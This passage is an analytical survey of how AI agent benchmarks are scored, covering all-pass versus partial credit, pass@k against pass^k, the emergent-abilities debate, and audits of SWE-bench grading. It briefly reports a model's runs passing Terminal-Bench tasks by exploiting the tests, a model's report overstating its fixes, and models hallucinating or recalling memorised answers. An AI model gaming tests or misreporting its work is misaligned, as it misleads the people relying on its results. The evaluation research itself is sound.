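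The top models differ more in tasks passed than in criteria met on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a separate leaderboard for Harvey's private tasks. In November, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6%, a gap of 1.7 points. Argon passed 27.1% of the tasks and Astra passed 16.3%, a gap of almost 11 points. Meta's Muse Ember was fifth on criteria but tied for second on tasks. With 120 tasks, however, the standard error of a 25% pass rate is about 4 points, so the order of the leaders by pass rate is mostly noise.

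Mistakes in the rubric or the grading also matter more under all-pass scoring. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks before the current version. These could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass, but would have lowered the share of criteria met by only a fraction of a percentage point. In the accounting benchmark described earlier, the model grader denied credit on about 2.5% of the criteria that experts had credited. If a grader made such errors independently at that rate, a flawless memo graded on 60 criteria would pass only about 22% of the time. Undeserved credit does less damage, because a response that should fail passes only if the grader wrongly credits every criterion the response missed.

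### Is an incomplete memo worth anything?

In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain why Harvey chose all-pass scoring. They argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missing risk could change the terms of a deal or surface after it closes. This is a good argument against reading the fraction of criteria passed as a measure of value, but a less convincing defence of counting every criterion equally. The benchmark's criteria range from conclusions and dollar amounts to formatting choices, and under all-pass scoring a missed formatting choice fails the task just as a missed risk does. The fraction also weights legal issues arbitrarily. In the paper's example task, a memo on a fictional acquisition, the rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues, with between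 four and nine criteria for each issue.

Heiner and colleagues use a rule between the two. An attempt can fail only on criteria of the two highest severities, which make up about six of the 21 criteria in an average task, but missing any one of them fails the attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, passes 52.2% of its attempts. In a task on unreliable fraud labels, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by claiming to have fixed the labelling while known problems remained. Partial credit would probably have favoured Opus. Whether Opus should score higher depends on how much a user would rely on the report, and the engineers who wrote the tasks make that judgement when they set the severities.

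A rubric that lists what a memo should contain can also miss content that should not be there. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore gives zero to any task with a material hallucination, an invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but ranks tenth with a score of 8.9%. It averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 0.06 and scores 15.0%, although it meets fewer of the criteria (93.8%). The leaderboard doesn't report all-pass rates without the hallucination check, so it is unclear how much of this reversal is due to the check.

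The reversal in the earlier example also occurred between two real models in Bank-World. On its 25 single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 to 0.438), but Opus fully passed more of its attempts (42.0% to 38.5%). Gemini had 28 partly successful attempts out of 200, and Opus had four. Most of Opus's failures therefore scored zero, partly because failing a mandatory requirement reduces the whole score to zero. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely on both measures, and a different set of tasks could easily undo the reversal.

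Partial credit is also an unreliable sign that a run will reach a correct final result. *scBench-Long* (2026) tests agents on long analyses in cell biology. A program checks the final result, and model graders score the work against a rubric. Only 11.7% of 1,068 runs reached a correct result, yet all but two of the 1,068 earned some rubric credit. Even in the top tenth of runs by rubric score, fewer than half (47 of 106) succeeded. Such scores can help a developer find where runs go wrong, but they are of little use to a customer who needs the right result.

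### Credit above the reference

Partial credit gives the same score to all runs that do better than a pass requires. This matters when a task's result is a quantity that agents can keep improving, such as speed or a contest score. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that many benchmarks stop separating the best agents because scores are capped at a pass, not because the tasks have become too easy.

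Dong and colleagues' main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants seek the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. They rescored the stored runs of 145 models and sorted the top ten into tiers, going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The contest score produces three tiers. If a run instead passes by matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten all fall into one tier. Adding partial credit below the median does not help separate the models, because nearly half of all runs are already above it. Keeping pass/fail below the median and adding credit only above it restores all three tiers.

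The collapse is hypothetical, because ALE-Bench has never officially used pass/fail scoring. The table shows how many tiers Dong and colleagues found among the leading models on ALE-Bench and three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit, capped | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
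| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Credit beyond the reference can make models harder to tell apart. On SWE-fficiency, in which seven models tried to speed up real software, partial credit capped at the expert's speedup separates the models best, and adding credit above that cap distinguishes one fewer tier of models. The official score is continuous but does not separate the models, because it is a harmonic mean, which a few very low results can drag down. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the official pass/fail rule, based on medals, already separates the models well, and a few extreme values make the differences between models less clear in the uncapped score. Extra credit above the reference seems to help mainly when nearly all the leading models have reached it.

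Raising the pass mark is the usual remedy for a saturated benchmark, but it has limits on ALE-Bench. Dong and colleagues raised the mark from the median human to the contest winner. This divides the top ten of the 95 models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of the 46 earlier models then score zero on every task. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models puts the later top ten in one tier. A continuous score can cover both groups, making it possible to track progress over several years.

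A score with more tiers is not necessarily more valid. For the later models, the uncapped score's rank correlation with the contests' own human rating scale is only 0.02 higher than that of pass/fail, and the difference could be zero. The stronger evidence for the uncapped score is that it makes rankings from two random halves of the tasks agree somewhat better.

### The clipped log-ratio

Credit above the reference needs a scale. Dong and colleagues let $J$ be the quantity a run achieves, $J_{\text{base}}$ a baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the result of a human or expert. A run that passes the benchmark's validity check scores

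$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

and an invalid run scores zero. Matching the baseline gives 0 and matching the reference gives 1. Suppose that a database query takes 80 seconds at first and 20 seconds after an expert has improved it. An agent that gets it down to 40 seconds has made half the expert's progress on this scale, since two such halvings lead from 80 to 20, and scores 0.5. An agent that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. At 1 second the formula would give 3.16, which the clip reduces to 3.

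A linear scale gives different scores depending on the unit. The 5-second query scores $(80-5)/(80-20) = 1.25$ when measured in seconds saved, but 5 when measured in queries per minute. The logarithmic scale gives 2 in both cases. Dong and colleagues derive it from the requirement that credit should add up when improvements compound, so that $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are successive improvements as ratios. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm.

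The requirement is reasonable for comparing skill, but it is a choice. Going from 80 seconds to 40 earns the same credit as going from 10 to 5, though a user who cares about total waiting time would value the first improvement eight times as much. The clip at 3 is also a convention. Without it, a task whose reference barely beats the baseline could dominate the average. For example, one SWE-fficiency task with an expert speedup of 1.001 would account for a third of the score. On ALE-Bench, the exact clip value matters little because it affects only 4% of runs.

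Most agent benchmarks don't provide a measured quantity to put into the formula. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compare a measured quantity with a threshold and then discard the quantity. They found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. Allowing scores above the current maximum would not fix SWE-bench anyway, because errors in its tests affect scores by more than the gaps between agents ranked next to each other.

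They then ran four models three times each on 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie under pass/fail scoring. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, every run by these three models passes, but the median speedup is 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task about recovering a damaged model, the median error ranges from 0.016 to 0.60.

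The differences on single tasks are large, but the rerun does little to establish an overall order. Scoring by the printed quantities distinguishes four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass/fail does. The additional pair, Opus and Gemini, is no longer distinguishable when only passing runs are compared. Two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and both stood out in the printed quantity. A score without a cap would reward such exploits more than pass/fail does, so it needs a stricter validity check.

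Passing runs also differ in cost. Among six statistically tied agents on the full Terminal-Bench, the median number of tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a score combining cost and quality would mostly rank the models by cost.

### Success at least once and success every time

For repeated attempts, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analyse the standard estimates of pass@k and pass^k. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a task, these are

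$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over tasks. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. The first formula gives the share of these groups that contain at least one success, and the second the share that contain nothing else.

Suppose two models each attempt two tasks ten times. Model A solves each task six times. Model B solves the first task every time and the second task once. There are 45 ways to pick two attempts out of ten. For A, on each task, six of the 45 pairs contain only failures and 15 contain only successes. For B, every pair on the first task contains only successes. On the second task, nine pairs contain one success and the other 36 contain only failures.

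| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A leads if one success is enough, and B leads if both attempts must succeed. The reason is how the successes are spread. If a model's probability of success has a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $v$ across tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^2 = \mu^2 + v, \qquad \text{pass@}2 = 2\mu - \mu^2 - v$$

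Variation between tasks raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount, and the two always add up to twice pass@1. If two models have equal pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 must therefore have the lower pass^2.

At larger values of $k$, pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ can rank models in opposite orders. Rupawalla ran four models eight times on each of 25 multi-turn banking tasks, in which a simulated employee supplies information and approves actions. Ranking the models by pass@8 reversed their order by pass^8.

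| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |

Sol's 20% corresponds to five tasks, so the figures are imprecise. More attempts would only partly help. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of an average pass rate over $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each is

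$$\frac{1}{M}\left(v + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of success on a task and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over tasks. Extra attempts shrink the second term but leave $v$ untouched, and only more tasks can reduce its contribution. Opus's pass@1 has an interval from 30.5% to 57.5% despite 200 attempts.

Larger benchmarks show the same gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7% and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks last of 11 models on pass@1, at 0.28, just behind Kimi K3 at 0.29. When the score requires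 all eight of eight attempts to succeed, Gemini ties for third place at 0.18, while Kimi scores zero.

Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can identify a correct attempt and failed attempts do no harm, such as searching for a proof that software can verify. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the four models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. A later correct attempt would not return the money, so pass@k would overstate how useful these agents are to a bank.

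Both measures also depend on what counts as a pass on a single attempt. Ye and colleagues count an attempt as a pass if its score reaches 0.75, and they recomputed their pass^3 ranking with other cutoffs. The Kendall correlation with the original ranking was 0.89 at a cutoff of 0.70, 0.93 at 0.80, and 0.74 at 0.90. A correlation of 0.74 means that roughly one pair of models in eight changed order.

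### The dispute over emergent abilities

The arithmetic of all-pass scoring was also central to a dispute about how AI abilities grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them and they appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. Such jumps would make dangerous or useful abilities hard to predict.

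In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring could produce the jumps. Exact matching gives credit only if every token of an answer is right, so it works like an all-pass rule with one check per token. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
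|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the upper row looks like a long plateau followed by a jump in the lower row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out formally how a cutoff on a continuous score can have the same effect. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the pass mark is 70. As the average score rises from 60 to 80, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98%.

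According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the idea by replotting published results with continuous measures, and they found mostly smooth improvement but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

Later work supports them on some tasks but not on all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases, and cites four studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous measures or inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which an all-or-nothing metric cannot have caused. But these jumps occurred while a small model was training, and the original claim was about jumps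 between finished models of different sizes.

Another reply, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that the dispute depends on whether a metric reflects mastery of the task, and not only on its mathematical form. A smooth curve of token accuracy does not show that a small model can partly add two numbers, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Emergence* (2025) distinguishes discontinuity from unpredictability and points out that the new abilities surprised even the models' designers. Continuous measures make surprise less likely only if researchers track them in advance and know how they translate into fully correct answers. On the ten-token task, researchers who expect per-token accuracy to rise from 80% to 90% can predict that the share of fully correct answers will roughly triple.

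## SWE-bench: what unit tests accept and what maintainers accept

Rescoring a stored run changes the scoring rule but keeps the grader's verdict on every check. On SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI coding, researchers have changed the grader instead. Many agents' finished code is public, so researchers can regrade the same work with stricter or looser tests, or ask the software's maintainers to judge it.

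### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that a developer has already resolved through a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the main code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It replies with a patch, a set of edits to the code, so the response format is free-form.

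A program grader then runs two sets of unit tests, which the agent never sees. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the developer's own fix is applied. The tests in the second set pass both before and after that fix, and they show whether the agent's patch has broken something else. A patch must pass every test in both sets, so this is all-pass scoring.

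The developers wrote the first set of tests to confirm one particular fix, but the benchmark uses it to judge any fix. The tests can therefore reject a patch that solves the problem (a false fail) or accept one that does not (a false pass).

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of a false fail. The issue, in the web framework Django, is that a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0", a string that does not appear in the issue. A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

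False passes are harder to establish. In another Django task, the code hands a database password to a second program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only text passwords. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that pass this test but fail a stricter one that uses a numeric password, and it counts all 25 as wrong. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the requirement comes from the developer's fix. Someone who thinks the issue leaves this open would say the stricter test produces false fails.

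SWE-bench's grading software can also give a patch the wrong verdict because it misreads the test logs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies and audits, describes a project called UTBoost that corrected how the software reads those logs. That correction alone changed 79 patch verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark on which most developers have reported results.

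OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to reduce false fails. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The final benchmark has 500 tasks. The developers had no separate scale for tests that are too easy to pass, only a free-text field for other problems, so there was little reason to expect fewer false passes in Verified.

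### What four maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that pass the benchmark's unit tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about current agents.

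The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR assumed in its main analysis that they would reject every patch that had failed the tests.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Individual reviews are evidently noisy, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. In the simplest case, maintainers accept a mergeable patch 68% of the time and never accept an unmergeable one. If half of a model's patches are mergeable, they will then accept 34% of its patches (0.68 × 0.50 = 0.34), and dividing by 0.68 recovers the half. The test scores don't need this adjustment because every original patch passes the tests.

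After the adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it the gap was 34.9 points. If $a$ is the average test score and $m$ the average merge rate, then

$$a - m = 34.9, \qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives an $a$ of about 58% and an $m$ of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers would have merged well under half of the work that the tests had passed, and a little over half if one allows for their strictness with human work.

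The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't include. Moving the baseline by that much in either direction gives a gap of about 20 to 27 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches as code already in their project, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.

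A second measure depends less on a reviewer's taste. The maintainers estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored 80% or higher. When METR counted scores of at least 80% as a pass, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

### Why they refused, and which models lost most

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue, or fixed it but broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was hardly better because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

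Changing the grader therefore lowered some models' scores more than others'. METR also expressed both verdicts as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at it half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
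| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. This ranking is uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the estimates require extrapolation. METR is confident only in the overall drop.

It is similarly cautious about the trend. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error is 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores. These results only weakly support the idea that agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code.

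METR does not present the gap as a limit on the models' abilities. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviews were also not fully realistic. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, although they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

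That concession mattered in METR's *Research Update*, a smaller forerunner from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' hidden tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, but the hidden tests could not have caught most of these faults.

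### OpenAI's audits

METR mostly studied patches that had passed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) instead reports an audit of 138 tasks from Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. One test for pylint, a code checker, imports a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working patch that gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the issue description omits. For example, a pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The benchmark gives the agent only one of them but tests for all three. Another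 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a model had failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues make this point and add that an estimate for all of Verified would need a representative sample. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks in Verified are flawed, even if every task that o3 solved reliably is sound.

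OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 (34.1%) were classed as broken. Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass.

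Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at spotting tests that are too strict than tests that are too easy.

### How a model passes a broken task

By the time of the audit, the best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on Pro's public tasks, or about 587 of 731. If the pipeline is right, only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, which raises the minimum number of broken tasks passed to 105.

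Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, since they make a task easier than it should be. But the pipeline found this fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the most common problem in 9.4%, or about 69. Even a model that passed all of those would still have to pass 26 to 36 tasks with some other fault.

A strict test rejects many correct patches, but an agent can still pass by guessing the required name or wording. Existing code often suggests a likely one. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that at least 90% of the leading agents pass even though the tests require one arbitrary choice, such as an exact error message.

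A model may also have memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them depends on a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. In February OpenAI found such leaks much rarer in Pro, but *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 had a note beside the Pro score about evidence of memorisation.

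When a task requires a detail it doesn't state, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage over an equally skilled model that hasn't. The difference between their scores is then a method effect. Rescoring models on only the sound tasks would help, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks.

### Why METR found only one wrongly rejected issue

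METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests, which looks doubtful after these audits. To check, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), and METR's results hardly changed when it recalculated them with that error rate.

Most of the conflict comes from how the samples were selected. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, and unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. They were not a random sample, but nobody selected them for repeated failure, and METR was studying weaker agents, which had many reasons to fail besides unfair tests.

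Suppose the tests for the 82 flawed tasks in Verified reject every correct patch, while the tests for the other 418 accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. The first agent below would then score about 58%, the average test score in METR's study.

| | Agent that writes a correct patch for 70% of tasks | Agent that writes a correct patch for 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on sound tasks | 125 | 21 |
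| Failures on flawed tasks | 82 | 82 |
| Correct patches among all failures | 57 | 78 |
| Share of failures that are false fails | 28% | 76% |

Both columns use the same tests, but the stronger agent has solved nearly every task except those with faulty tests, so those tests cause most of its remaining failures.

METR also set a higher standard for a valid patch. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a patch that the tests had rejected. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with working patches that failed, the 28% would fall to about 11%, or three of 27 issues. METR found one (3.7%), and a difference of two could easily be chance. Its result is compatible with OpenAI's, but it would be unwise to apply the 3.7% to today's agents.

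Random samples avoid the problem of selection. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had a model grade patches for 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The model judged that the tests had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. The sample is small, and Datacurve has an interest in the result because it has a rival benchmark.

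Aggarwal and Hu instead covered both benchmarks in full. They had two models read each task's description and tests and decide whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro's public tasks. The top 30 agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

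Hard tasks might be flagged for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests, without seeing any agent's patch, and reran them. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case closely related to the reported one. The 61% therefore includes some faulty patches, and Aggarwal and Hu treat it as an upper bound on how many of these patches failed because the tests were too strict.

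### Stricter tests and the order of agents

Yu and colleagues added tests to catch false passes. Their system has a language model write tests for the parts of the code that the developer's fix affects. It then generates plausible but faulty versions of the fix, finds the ones that still pass, and writes more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from Pro, so Pro's tests were no better even though its tasks are harder.

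Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as incorrect, which is probably true of most but not all. In 53 of the 500 tasks, they found that some of the new tests copied peculiarities of the developer's fix, and they revised or removed those tests. They report this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues point out, that figure is a share of tasks, and it does not show how many valid patches the final tests reject. A closer look at 100 rejected patches attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but it doesn't settle this either, because every category in the scheme was some kind of error.

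Dong and colleagues examined how the stricter tests affect the ranking of agents. The tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed, eight changed order.

As a control, Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, regardless of whether the patches were correct. This also reversed about eight pairs, with a 95% range of four to 11. Neighbours typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two tasks, so almost any change of this size will reorder them. The top agent's fall to fifth place is therefore poor evidence that it writes worse code than the four agents now above it.

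Comparing groups of agents also reveals a systematic effect. The agents' rejection rates differ by more than chance would produce. The top tier included 23 of the 30 agents under the original tests but only five under the stricter tests. Random deletion adds noise and should make agents harder to separate, so the smaller top tier probably reflects real differences in how often their passing patches are wrong. The 18 agents that dropped out of the top tier remain almost indistinguishable from one another.

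Adding tests cannot remove a false fail, because a patch that failed the old tests still fails the larger set, and loosening tests cannot remove a false pass. Taken at face value, the stricter tests lower the average score on Verified by 14.6 points, while the looser ones would add 45 tasks, or 9 points, to the median agent's score. The two errors partly cancel, so a total score might be only a few points off while the benchmark scores many individual tasks wrongly, which is a serious problem for anyone who analyses the score matrix item by item.

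### Do maintainers and tests measure the same thing?

Unit tests and maintainer reviews partly measure the same thing, since both are supposed to establish whether a patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. If a patch passes the tests but a maintainer rejects it because it doesn't work, either the tests or the maintainer must be wrong. A rejection over style or project standards doesn't contradict the tests, because they don't check for either. METR's 24-point gap includes both kinds of rejection. It therefore measures how far off someone would be if they read a test score as the share of issues an agent can close without further help, and shouldn't be read as the tests' error rate.

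Maintainers can also be wrong about whether code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes written by coding agents. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the intended speedup on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Researchers can't always tell whether a patch is correct either, even after reading it carefully. Wu and colleagues describe a study that closely examined 77 passing patches whose behaviour differed from the developer's fix. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The issues often don't specify what should happen where the two versions differ.

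Tests are the better choice for comparing agents of clearly different ability, because they are cheap to run and apply the same standard to every agent. They are much less useful for choosing among the top agents. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on Verified solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51. The software around a model can change its score by as much as 29.8 points, which is more than the full range of scores among the top 30.

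A maintainer's verdict is more relevant than unit tests to a team that plans to merge and maintain an agent's code, but it is expensive and doesn't transfer well between projects. METR's adjusted gap was 18.3 points on scikit-learn and 43.1 on pytest, so a team with its own standards might find almost any figure in between.

One compromise is to collect the maintainers' standards once and reuse them. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, takes this approach in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which open-source maintainers write a rubric for each task. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. The score includes partial credit, so it is not a merge rate, but the rubrics cover design and thoroughness, which unit tests usually miss.

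Teams that expect to correct an agent's work may care more about how long the corrections take. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated that the patches that had passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human work on average before they could be merged. The original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per issue. Neither a refusal to merge nor a score of zero shows that difference. The 26-minute estimate is rough because METR's staff made it for only four patches and did not make the corrections.

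## Olympiad proofs and research reports: model graders working from a rubric

Maintainers' reviews take a lot of time, and many kinds of work have no equivalent of a unit test. Evaluators therefore often have a model grade proofs and long reports against a rubric. Mathematics contests are a good first test of this practice because their juries have long marked proofs against written schemes and experienced markers usually agree.

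### Final answers against proofs

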